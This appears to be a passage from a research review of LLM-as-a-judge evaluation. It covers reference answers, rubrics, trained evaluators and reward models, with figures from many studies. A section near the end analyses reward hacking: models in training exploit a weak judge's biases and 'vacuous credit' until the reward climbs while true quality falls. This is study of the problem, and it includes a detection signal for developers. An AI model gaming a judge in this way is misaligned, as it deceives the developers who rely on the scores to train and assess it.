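The last column of the table gives the accuracy that someone would report after trusting the judge. To see where Qwen3-14B's figure comes from, imagine 1,000 responses, of which 204 are correct and 796 are wrong. Without a reference it rejects 41.1% of the correct ones, so it accepts the other 58.9%, and it accepts 45.7% of the wrong ones:

0.204 × 0.589 + 0.796 × 0.457 = 0.120 + 0.364 = 0.484, or 48.4%.

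The judge accepts about 120 correct responses and 364 wrong ones, so three quarters of the answers it approves are wrong, and the systems look more than twice as accurate as they are. Its verdicts match the answer key 55.2% of the time, compared with 79.6% for a judge that rejected everything.

Opus without a reference judges 23.0% of responses correct, close to the true 20.4%, but this is partly luck because its errors mostly cancel. Out of 1,000 responses, it would wrongly reject about 63 correct ones and wrongly accept about 88 incorrect ones. With the retrieved material, the errors cancel almost completely (68 against 71), yet the judge still rejects a third of the correct answers, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct.

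Without a reference, both Qwen judges also ranked the worst of the six systems first. That system answered from memory and got only 4.2% of its answers correct. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Perhaps the judges easily accept a plausible number stated without hesitation when nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

Han and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.07 for Qwen3-14B on six systems, which means that it put 8 of the 15 pairs in the right order and 7 in the wrong one, as a random ranking would. They call this an inverted leaderboard, but the order wasn't reversed. Opus got 13 of the 15 pairs right without a reference and all 15 with one. In the *CritiqueLLM* experiments, averaging over many responses ranked models well even without references, but averaging can't be relied on when a judge's errors favour one kind of system.

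Without the reference answer, Opus accepted 46.6% of the database system's wrong answers, compared with between 6% and 11% for the systems that searched text. As a result, it put the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Showing Opus the queries and their results cut false acceptances to 26.0%. It detected, for example, that some queries had computed a mean where the question asked for a median. With the reference answer, it accepted only 0.8% of the wrong answers.

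### Two causes of the loss

A judge can lack an answer either because it can't work the answer out from a question that contains everything needed, or because it is missing information that reasoning can't supply.

Converting an oven temperature, the ten MT-Bench problems, and the maths and code tasks all require working out an answer. Asking GPT-4 to reason cut its failures on the MT-Bench problems from 14 to six, and the small Qwen 3 judges gained a lot from thinking on maths and code.

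Even a perfect reasoner would struggle to check the median efficiency of several hundred solar cells without a reference, because the records aren't in the prompt and no model is likely to have memorised them in a usable form. On questions that compare two materials or ask about a trend, Opus's verdicts without a reference were no better than chance, with a kappa of at most 0.09. With the reference, kappa was 0.90 for comparisons and 0.92 for trends.

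So a stronger judge should recover only the accuracy lost because the judge couldn't work out the answer. If the judge lacks the necessary data, someone has to supply it, and a reference answer is one compact way to do that. Database access might also work, since the judge could then compute the answer as Han and colleagues did. The database queries that helped Opus catch errors were a partial version of this.

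The distinction between the two isn't perfectly sharp. Larger models store more facts, so a frontier model may have a date that counts as missing data for a 7B judge. A larger model won't help with recent events, private documents or figures that someone has to compute from many sources.

Many questions need both knowledge and reasoning. To answer the lease question, a judge has to know the accounting rule and then apply it. Krumdick and colleagues recorded only whether the judge's answer was right, so we can't tell from their results how many of GPT-4o's failures a better reasoner would avoid. I would guess quite a lot, given how much models have improved at this kind of problem, but nobody has published a rerun with current judges.

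Han and colleagues' results on the simplest questions suggest that a reference also clarifies what a question is asking. These questions ask for a single figure from a single paper, yet Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers without a reference, and 30.0% when it had the retrieved passages. A paper on solar cells usually reports several devices, including untreated ones made for comparison, so a response can quote a real figure, such as an efficiency of 16.5%, that belongs to the wrong device. The reference shows which device the question meant. A clearer question or a precise marking rule might prevent this part of the loss in accuracy without a reference answer.

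### Whether judges err towards leniency

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that without a reference, the judges they tested erred mostly by giving credit to wrong answers. Working in three languages, they first assessed each judge's knowledge of the task, then compared its verdicts with and without a reference and with the reference in different positions in the prompt.

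Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. This is the most extreme result, not a typical error rate. A reversal isn't necessarily a correction, but the changes generally agreed with human annotations where Kranti and Vajjala had them for comparison.

The solar-cell results only partly fit this. Qwen3-8B was lenient, accepting 58.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 22.4% of correct ones. Qwen3-14B made both mistakes about equally often. Opus was strict, rejecting 30.7% of correct answers and accepting 11.1% of wrong ones. A more capable judge may be more likely to reject a claim it can't verify, but three judges on one topic are too few to establish this.

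Because the direction of the error varies, a developer can't correct for it by lowering every score. Kranti and Vajjala recommend first grading a sample with references to find out how far the judge can be trusted without them. This takes less work than writing a reference for every question. Here, a hundred solar-cell answers would have been enough to show that both Qwen judges were accepting about half of the wrong ones.

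### What is known about trained evaluators

The MT-Bench, finance and solar-cell studies all prompted general models to judge. None tested Prometheus or another trained evaluator, so their figures may not apply to such evaluators. Without a reference answer, a trained evaluator might lose less accuracy than a general model because it was trained to grade, or more because it was trained to grade with a reference.

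Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, tested Prometheus 2 without reference answers. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up relevant passages and a language model answers from them. The larger 8x7B version of Prometheus 2 received the passages, the question, the response and a rubric Sardana adapted to each dataset. It had to score incorrect responses lower than correct ones.

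The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Prometheus 2 was compared with several other detectors, including GPT-4o mini prompted as a judge and TLM, a commercial method that combines a model's assessment of an answer with how consistently it gives that answer.

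| Dataset | What the questions require | How Prometheus 2 did |
|---|---|---|
| PubmedQA | Reading medical abstracts | Among the best two, and very effective |
| ELI5 | Simple explanations of difficult ideas | Among the best two, but no detector did very well |
| CovidQA | Reading research on Covid-19 | Behind TLM, in the next group with GPT-4o mini |
| FinanceBench | Finding figures in company filings | Behind TLM and GPT-4o mini |
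| FinQA | Combining figures from financial reports | Behind TLM and GPT-4o mini |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic on a passage | Not very useful |

In one ELI5 example, the passage says that nitrogen-fixing bacteria live on the roots of legumes, but the response says they live on the roots of corn and wheat. A judge can catch this error by comparing the two texts. DROP has questions such as which team scored fewer points in the first half of a game. To check an answer, the judge has to find the right scores in the passage and add them up.

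The pattern fits the two causes fairly well. Prometheus 2 could do without a reference answer when the passage supplied the data and it mainly had to read, but it fell behind or failed when it also had to calculate. Its base model, Mixtral, dates from 2023, so a newer one would probably calculate better. FinanceBench is a partial exception, because Sardana describes its questions as straightforward, although his example requires dividing one figure by another.

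Sardana didn't run Prometheus 2 with reference answers, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost without them. The comparison with TLM also needs some caution, because the study's code is in a repository owned by Cleanlab, which makes TLM.

A second study, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), tested twelve judges on general chat prompts. Three of the judges, including a version of Prometheus 2, were trained for the job. Without a reference, the judges' scores changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this happens because most responses look good when a judge sees them alone. That could also lead a judge to accept wrong answers, but the prompts didn't test factual accuracy.

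Having a reference answer doesn't make a trained evaluator reliable on facts either. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used M-Prometheus to mark 1,440 answers to exam questions in several languages. The prompt included a reference answer in the language of the response, another in English, and a rubric about factual correctness. With a score of 4 or 5 counted as "correct", the 14B model had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% and the 7B model 72.1%.

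Some of those errors may come from converting a five-point score into a yes or no, since a correct but clumsy response could get a 3. The procedure also counted malformed output from the judge as a verdict of "incorrect". Even so, the 14B model was given the right answer twice and still misjudged almost a quarter of the responses, with correct and incorrect responses weighted equally.

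## What the rubric adds, and whether a judge can write its own

A judge that has the right answer still has to decide what else matters. In an invented example, someone asks for a one-sentence sign about the Forth Bridge, written for seven-year-olds, with the date it opened. There are two responses:

- A: "This cantilever railway bridge opened in 1890."
- B: "Trains have been rumbling over this giant red bridge since 1882!"

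The bridge opened in 1890. Work on it began in 1882, so B is wrong, although a child would probably enjoy it more.

A reference answer such as "This big red bridge opened in 1890, and trains still cross it today" exposes the mistake in B. But the judge can't tell from it whether a wrong date is worse than a hard word, and B is closer to it in tone. A rubric can rank the two faults, but it may leave out the date:

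| Rubric | Text | What the judge must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Is the sign accurate, clear and suited to its readers? | The date, which words are too hard, and which fault is worse |
| Prompt-specific | A sign with the wrong opening date scores at most 2. Take off one point for each word a seven-year-old wouldn't know. | The date, and which words are too hard |
| Prompt-specific, with the answer | A sign that doesn't give 1890 as the opening date scores at most 2. Take off one point for each word a seven-year-old wouldn't know. | Which words are too hard |

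With the second rubric, a judge that mistakenly dates the bridge's opening to 1882 will still choose B. The third rubric prevents this, but someone has to write a new one for each prompt, which takes about as much work as writing reference answers. The generic rubric could be used for every sign in a museum, but the judge would have to do most of the evaluation without its help.

### Whether a more detailed rubric helps

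Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested three levels of detail on eight datasets with human scores. The datasets covered 34 criteria, from fluency to how surprising a story is, and the judges never had a reference answer. The shortest prompt asked only for a quality score. The second named the criterion, and the third added a definition and a description of each score. These are the average Pearson correlations with human scores:

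| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | not reported | not reported | 0.266 |

The team's conclusion that judges gain little from highly detailed instructions holds for GPT-4 Turbo, which gained 0.054 from the name of the criterion and almost nothing from the rest of the rubric. But the full rubric added 0.058 for Llama 3 8B and 0.052 for Mistral, the general models closest in size to most open evaluators.

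The result for Prometheus 2 is harder to interpret. Murugadoss and colleagues report only its score with the full rubric, because the shorter prompts gave very poor results. A trained evaluator may need a rubric more than a general model does, or it may do badly on prompts unlike those in its training. Even with the full rubric, Prometheus 2 did worse than the Mistral model without evaluator training. This may be partly because the prompt had no reference answer, which Prometheus 2 was trained to use.

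A detailed rubric helped most when the criterion was unusual. On one set of stories, giving the judges the full rubric instead of only the criterion's name raised their average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340. On a set of news summaries, where the criteria were familiar ones such as fluency, it rose only from 0.369 to 0.376.

The rubric didn't make up for a judge's inability to solve the problem. On logical correctness, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. The weaker judges mostly gave high scores to incorrect solutions.

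In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and varying the level of detail in the prompt changed accuracy by only 0.4 points.

However, with the longest prompt, a smaller share of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers: 52.4%, compared with 81.3% for the shortest. An average judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. If that total stayed the same, switching from the shortest prompt to the longest would cut the wrong answers it accepts from about 17 to 11 and raise the correct answers it rejects from about 4 to 10. Someone using the verdicts to train a model might prefer the longest prompt for this reason, even though accuracy is unchanged.

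Every judge in this task had the verified answer, so the experiment can't show how much detail helps a judge that lacks one. The longer prompts also added worked examples and a reasoning procedure, either of which could have made the judges stricter. The flat accuracy results partly from how the answer key was made. For 553 of the 600 items, at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted the majority verdict as correct, so an error that most judges shared would count as a right answer.

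Neither study provides much evidence about small trained evaluators. The first has only one prompted result for Prometheus 2, and the second tested no such evaluators. The best evidence is still the Prometheus training ablation, in which, on ordinary chat prompts, leaving out the rubric did about as much harm as leaving out the reference.

In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models grade 1,200 student responses with and without the instructors' rubric. The rubric raised every model's correlation with the instructors' scores by 0.050 to 0.063. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best, rising from 0.829 to 0.888, while the instructors' correlation with one another was 0.949.

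The paper says the second prompt adds both the rubric and a correct answer, but the first prompt, as printed, already has a field for the correct answer. In either case, the rubric lists accepted solutions and common mistakes with their deductions, so the gain reflects the combined effect of criteria and answers.

### Changing the order and labels of the scores

The way a rubric is laid out can also change a judge's scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took the Prometheus 2 prompt and changed its layout while keeping the meaning the same. They put the description of a 5 first, shuffled the descriptions, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The judges were five general models, and the prompts had no reference answer. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores on BiGGen Bench:

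| Judge | Standard | Score 5 first | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.617 | 0.625 | 0.631 | 0.603 | 0.617 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.575 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.586 | 0.599 | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.563 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.550 | 0.576 | 0.545 | 0.563 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.531 | 0.546 | 0.503 | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Most of these differences are small. All five judges did better here when the description of a 5 came first, but three of the five did worse with that order on FLASK. A developer could test unconventional layouts, as the team recommends, but the results don't support a general rule.

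The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, was the least stable. Shuffling the rubric on Vicuna Bench lowered its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores, which served as the standard, from 0.728 to 0.605. GPT-4o's correlation fell only from 0.770 to 0.750.

Changing the reference's score had a larger effect. Li and colleagues gave the judges FLASK references with scores from 1 to 5. When the reference had a score of 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give responses a similar score. A reference with a score of 5 usually produced the best agreement with people. It also led DeepSeek-V3 to give fewer 5s. Without a reference, the model gave a 5 to more than half of all responses.

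These results support the Prometheus practice of using a top-scoring reference. But they don't isolate the effect of the score label, because the team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new text for each lower score. A judge might copy the reference's score of 2, or a bad answer might help it less than a good one. Attaching different scores to the same text would separate these explanations.

### Human rubrics against self-written ones

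If a judge could write a good rubric for each prompt, nobody would need to use a generic one to save money. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how close current models are to writing such rubrics. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, covering chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following, and safety.

They kept only difficult pairs, which had to meet at least one of three conditions:

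- The instruction has several requirements, some of them unstated. Someone who wants blockchain explained to their grandparents presumably doesn't want jargon.
- The worse response looks better. It may be at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident.
- Judge models make at least two errors of reasoning when they evaluate the pair.

Two annotators then wrote separate rubrics for each instruction without seeing the responses. A rubric had 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, most often 4 to 6. A senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on, and the team removed contradictions and repetition.

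Each judge chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
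| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Strong and weak judges alike scored 22 to 28 points higher with a human rubric than with a self-written one. GPT-4o mini with a human rubric beat Gemini 3 Pro with a self-written one by 13 points. The two open-weight judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, did as well as the closed ones once they had a human rubric.

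Without a rubric, some judges did worse than chance because the team had selected pairs likely to mislead them. The gap between judging with and without a rubric therefore applies to hard cases, and would probably be smaller on a random sample of prompts. An expert can also write a fact into a criterion, so part of the gain on science and coding questions may come from giving the judge answers rather than telling it what to look for.

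The small benefit of self-written rubrics is also uncertain. When the judges had no rubric, they gave a verdict without reasoning first. Writing and applying a rubric forces a judge to reason, which can improve its verdicts even if the rubric is poor. A later study let GPT-4o mini reason in both conditions and found the opposite on the same pairs. The model scored 56.1% without a rubric and 51.8% with one it had written itself.

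### More attempts at the same rubric

Zhang and colleagues found that giving judges more chances to write a good rubric made little difference to their accuracy. When the number of rubrics per prompt rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having the judges revise their rubrics also made almost no difference.

More human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen criteria from the human rubric and 85.3% with up to eight. In these tests, two human criteria gave better results than any amount of self-written material.

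One prompt suggests why. A user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge rejects that response and accepts one that assumes 3%. Adding more arithmetic questions to the rubric won't fix this, because the judge has misidentified what a good response would do.

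The problem was worst on safety. With rubrics it wrote using one method, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better response in only 25.3% of safety pairs, compared with 91.3% with the human rubrics. The team attributes the gap to missing criteria about when a model should refuse.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated rubrics with the human ones item by item. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and the team calls these hallucinations. That label seems too harsh, because two people can sensibly judge an essay by different standards. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the criteria were bad.

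A good rubric doesn't guarantee a good verdict, either. In one case, the human rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge identified that one response failed this requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation. A list of yes-or-no questions doesn't show which ones are essential, so explicit weights might prevent some of these errors.

### Judges trained to write criteria

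The RubricBench judges in the table were general models following a prompt. Training might make them better at writing rubrics, but the results so far are discouraging. The 32B version of RM-R1, which writes its own rubric for chat prompts, got only 38.9% of the chat pairs and 44.6% of all pairs right.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested another system, Rubric-ARM. It consists of two 8B models, one that proposes a rubric and one that judges with it, which take turns in reinforcement learning. Together they reached 48.6% on RubricBench. Sun and colleagues also gave the proposed rubrics to the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which helps separate the quality of the rubrics from the weakness of the small judge:

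| Rubric given to GPT-OSS-120B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM's | 52.0% |
| None | 55.2% |
| Its own | 59.0% |
| Human | 83.1% |

The large judge did slightly worse with the trained model's rubrics than with none. This is only one system, and its proposer is small, so a larger proposer might do better.

Self-written rubrics can do more harm on easier material. Across twelve categories from three general benchmarks for reward models, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. Judging by overall impression already worked well there, and the rubric seems to have replaced it with a worse method.

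### Learning criteria from people's preferences

Sun and colleagues think self-written rubrics fail because models describe good responses in general. Most responses to a prompt are fairly clear and complete, so asking about clarity and completeness rarely separates two of them. Their method, SVR, instead looks for criteria that explain why people preferred one response to another. It takes these preferences from HelpSteer3, a dataset with about 36,600 usable pairs, and works as follows:

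1. GPT-OSS-120B reads a prompt and both responses, knowing which one people preferred, and proposes criteria that the preferred response meets better. The program merges similar criteria into a bank, which ends up with 1,024 entries.
2. For each criterion, the judge decides whether each response passes and which is better. This gives a score z between −1.25 and 1.25, with positive values favouring the first response. A difference in passing counts for 1 and the direct preference for 0.25.
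3. A small network learns from the words of the prompt which criteria are relevant. Each criterion also gets an overall weight.
4. The program finds pairs that it still misjudges or barely gets right. GPT-OSS-120B writes plausible but worse responses to the same prompts, then proposes new criteria that would tell them apart from the preferred ones. The program drops criteria that have little effect and repeats the process, for three rounds in all.

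To judge a new pair, the program picks the six most important criteria for the prompt and adds up the results:

F = Σ αᵢ · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the prompt, wᵢ is that criterion's overall weight, and a positive F means the first response wins.

In the bridge example, suppose the two criteria are a correct date (α = 0.7, w = 1.5) and simple words (α = 0.3, w = 1). If the judge knows the date, sign A wins on the first criterion and loses on the second, giving F = 0.7 × 1.5 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1 × 1.25 = 0.94, so A wins overall. If both criteria counted equally, the two signs would tie. When Sun and colleagues gave all the selected criteria equal weight, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. Proposing criteria in the usual way, by asking what makes a response good, lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 73.5%.

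With the full method, GPT-OSS-120B came within 0.3 points of its accuracy with human rubrics, having been 24.1 points behind with its own. The same criteria also worked for other judges without retraining:

| Judge | SVR | Self-written rubric | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.4% | 57.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3% | 51.8% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.2% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
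| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4% | 53.9% | 55.3% |

Although a model writes the criteria, the judge still relies on outside information about what people value, which comes from the preferences in HelpSteer3, much as a verified reference supplies outside information about the facts. People only need to provide these preferences once, which is an advantage over writing a rubric for every prompt.

The overlap in errors also gives reason to doubt that SVR has learned what the human rubrics contain. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong on 197 pairs with SVR and 194 with human rubrics, but only 42 pairs were in both sets. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect about 33 shared pairs. Some pairs are presumably harder than others, so two methods that assess the same qualities should share more mistakes.

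It is also surprising how rarely SVR selects technical criteria. Of the 45,693 selections that the paper counts on RubricBench, 2 were of criteria specific to science and maths, and 32 were of criteria specific to code. Yet SVR's accuracy was 82.4% on science and maths and 83.4% on code, compared with 64.4% and 59.0% for self-written rubrics. A single criterion per prompt was enough to reach 81.5% overall. It's hard to see how one general criterion would help the same judge find so many more technical errors.

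SVR may benefit from how Zhang and colleagues chose their pairs. The worse response in RubricBench is often longer or more elaborate, so a criterion against unrequested content could pick the right response without detecting what is wrong with the other. In one example from the paper, SVR correctly prefers a short email to a longer one for roughly this reason. RubricBench also draws some pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the benchmark, but the remaining examples may still reflect the same preferences.

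On the three general benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric. SVR avoided the drop in scores that self-written rubrics caused there, but its large gain on RubricBench didn't carry over. Comparing SVR with a rule that always chooses the shorter response would help show how much of the RubricBench gain comes from better criteria.

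## What reward models need on open-ended prompts

A reward model is a judge that scores another model's responses during training. The model in training responds to a large set of prompts, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. On maths problems, a program can do the scoring by comparing each final answer with an answer key. There is no answer key for open-ended prompts, such as a request for a polite note to a neighbour about a barking dog. A training set may contain tens of thousands of these prompts, and developers rarely have a reference answer for each one.

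### The 2023 preference tests

In 2023, Kim and colleagues suggested that Prometheus could become a universal reward model that scores by whatever criterion the user writes. They tested it without reference answers on pairs of responses that people had already compared. These included the 221 pairs in HHH Alignment, which cover helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They also included the MT-Bench human judgments, which allow ties, so random guessing is right only about 34% of the time.

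| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.00% | 34.26% |
| StanfordNLP reward model | 58.82% | 44.79% |
| Almost reward model | 76.02% | 49.90% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 73.76% | 52.34% |
| Prometheus 13B | 79.19% | 57.72% |
| GPT-4 | 88.69% | 63.87% |

Prometheus 13B beat its base model, Llama-2-Chat, by more than 5 points on both tests, and it also beat two open reward models trained on preferences. This is a good result for an evaluator trained only to grade single responses. On HHH Alignment, the gain over the base model amounts to 12 pairs. The percentages for each category imply that Prometheus got 12 more pairs right on honesty and 4 more on helpfulness, but 3 fewer on harmlessness and 1 fewer in the remaining category.

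On HHH Alignment, the team broke ties by rescoring both responses until one scored higher, with the sampling temperature set to 1.0 so that scores varied between runs.

Suppose Prometheus gives response A a 5 in 40% of runs and a 4 in the rest, and gives response B a 5 in 20% of runs and a 4 in the rest. In one run, A wins with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, B wins with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and they tie with probability 0.56. When they don't tie, A wins 0.32/0.44, or 73%, of the time. Resampling can therefore reveal a weak preference for A, while single scores used in training would show no difference more than half the time.

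Kim and colleagues said this procedure made the comparison with other ranking models "not exactly fair". They found that Prometheus can often pick the response people prefer without a reference, but they left training with it to future work, so their results don't show what happens when another model learns to raise the scores Prometheus gives it.

### Why a good judge can become a bad reward

A preference test uses a fixed set of responses, but a model's responses change during training. The model generates many kinds of answer and shifts toward those that score well, including any that the judge wrongly accepts.

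Suppose a model answers 30% of its prompts correctly. The judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, so its plain accuracy is 93%. Training then removes every kind of answer that the judge rejects and leaves the others in their original proportions. The model now gives 7 wrong answers for every 30 correct ones, so 19% of its answers are wrong, and the judge accepts all of them. The judge hasn't changed, but its false acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 100%.

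If the judge also rejected a tenth of the correct answers, training would remove those too, but 27 of the original 30 would remain. False rejections are therefore usually less serious here. They could still do harm on open-ended prompts if the rejected answers share a style or an opinion, because the model would stop producing answers with that style or opinion.

The example is also optimistic, because wrong answers that the judge accepts may be easier to write than correct ones. If so, the share of wrong answers would grow.

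*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score with a simple formula:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B. Random errors tend to cancel over many responses, but a bias favours the same kind of response every time, so training can exploit it.

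*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges used to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 92% of rubric criteria, while GPT-4o mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected:

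| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise with GPT-4o mini doesn't by itself prove hacking, because random mistakes by the judge will make up more of a model's new credits once it stops improving. But random mistakes wouldn't explain why the reward from GPT-4o mini kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off.

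The model trained with GPT-4o mini also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, which scores responses to medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training. The team ran each configuration only once, but larger 14B and 32B models showed the same rise in wrongly awarded credit with the weak judge on medical prompts.

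The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. They credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, when they inferred something the response didn't state, or when the response was only on topic. If a rubric requires the note about the dog to propose a time to talk, a judge might accept "I'd love to find a time to talk". *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high marks for empty assurances or generic safety advice that lack the required content.

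Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the trained model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same model was to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer could stop training there to avoid some of the damage from a weak judge.

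### Telling the judge how to use a reference

If a judge accepts too many bad responses when it has no reference, a developer could have a stronger model write references for all the prompts. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether such references improve a judge, then used them in training.

They tested 11 open models as judges on 1,385 pairs from five datasets with human preferences. The judges compared each pair in both orders. One set of prompts came from LLMBar, an earlier benchmark for judges, and the team wrote the other. The table shows average accuracy:

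| Prompt | No reference | Judge's own reference | GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's | 72.3% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Shi and colleagues' | 73.7% | not reported | 79.1% |

Adding GPT-4o's reference to the otherwise unchanged LLMBar prompt raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and changing the prompt without adding a reference raised it by 1.4. Doing both raised it by 6.8, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The judges apparently needed instructions on how to use the reference. The new prompt instructs them to check facts against it, compare how closely each response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it.

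The last of these instructions could penalise a good response for saying something the reference leaves out, which is the main danger of a single reference. It did no overall harm here, but the datasets may not test this danger well. The team excluded brainstorming and open questions from one dataset, HREF, partly because they are more subjective. Another, LLMBar-Adversarial, has attractive responses that depart from the prompt's instruction, so a reference that follows it should be especially useful.

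Weaker judges gained the most:

| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 87.6% |

Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse with the reference, despite the paper's claim that every model improved. GPT-4o gained little, which is unsurprising because it was using its own answers as references.

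In the Prometheus 2 experiment, by contrast, the weaker general models gained less from a reference than GPT-4 did. The explicit instructions may account for the difference, since a small model might be able to compare two texts but do so only when told to. The newer small judges may also be better at comparing texts.

References can help a judge even when they don't come from a frontier model. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, references from Tulu 2 7B, an older small model, raised average accuracy on four of the datasets from 71.0% to 73.1%, while GPT-4o's references raised it to 73.5%. The Tulu references barely helped Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.4%.

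Shi and colleagues also report that human-edited references helped frontier judges. On LLMBar-Adversarial, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% with its own references to 88.4% with the edited ones. But an expert edited only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged. Edits limited to those pairs could hardly lower its score, so this is weak evidence that human editing helps in general.

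### Training a model as its own judge

Shi and colleagues then trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, on 60,000 general instructions. The procedure had five steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger open model, wrote a reference answer to each instruction. This cost about $40 in total.
2. The team fine-tuned the smaller model to reproduce these answers.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote five new responses to each instruction.
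4. The same model, now acting as the judge with the reference in its prompt, compared every pair of its own responses. Five responses make ten pairs, so this took 600,000 comparisons.
5. The best and worst responses to each instruction became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

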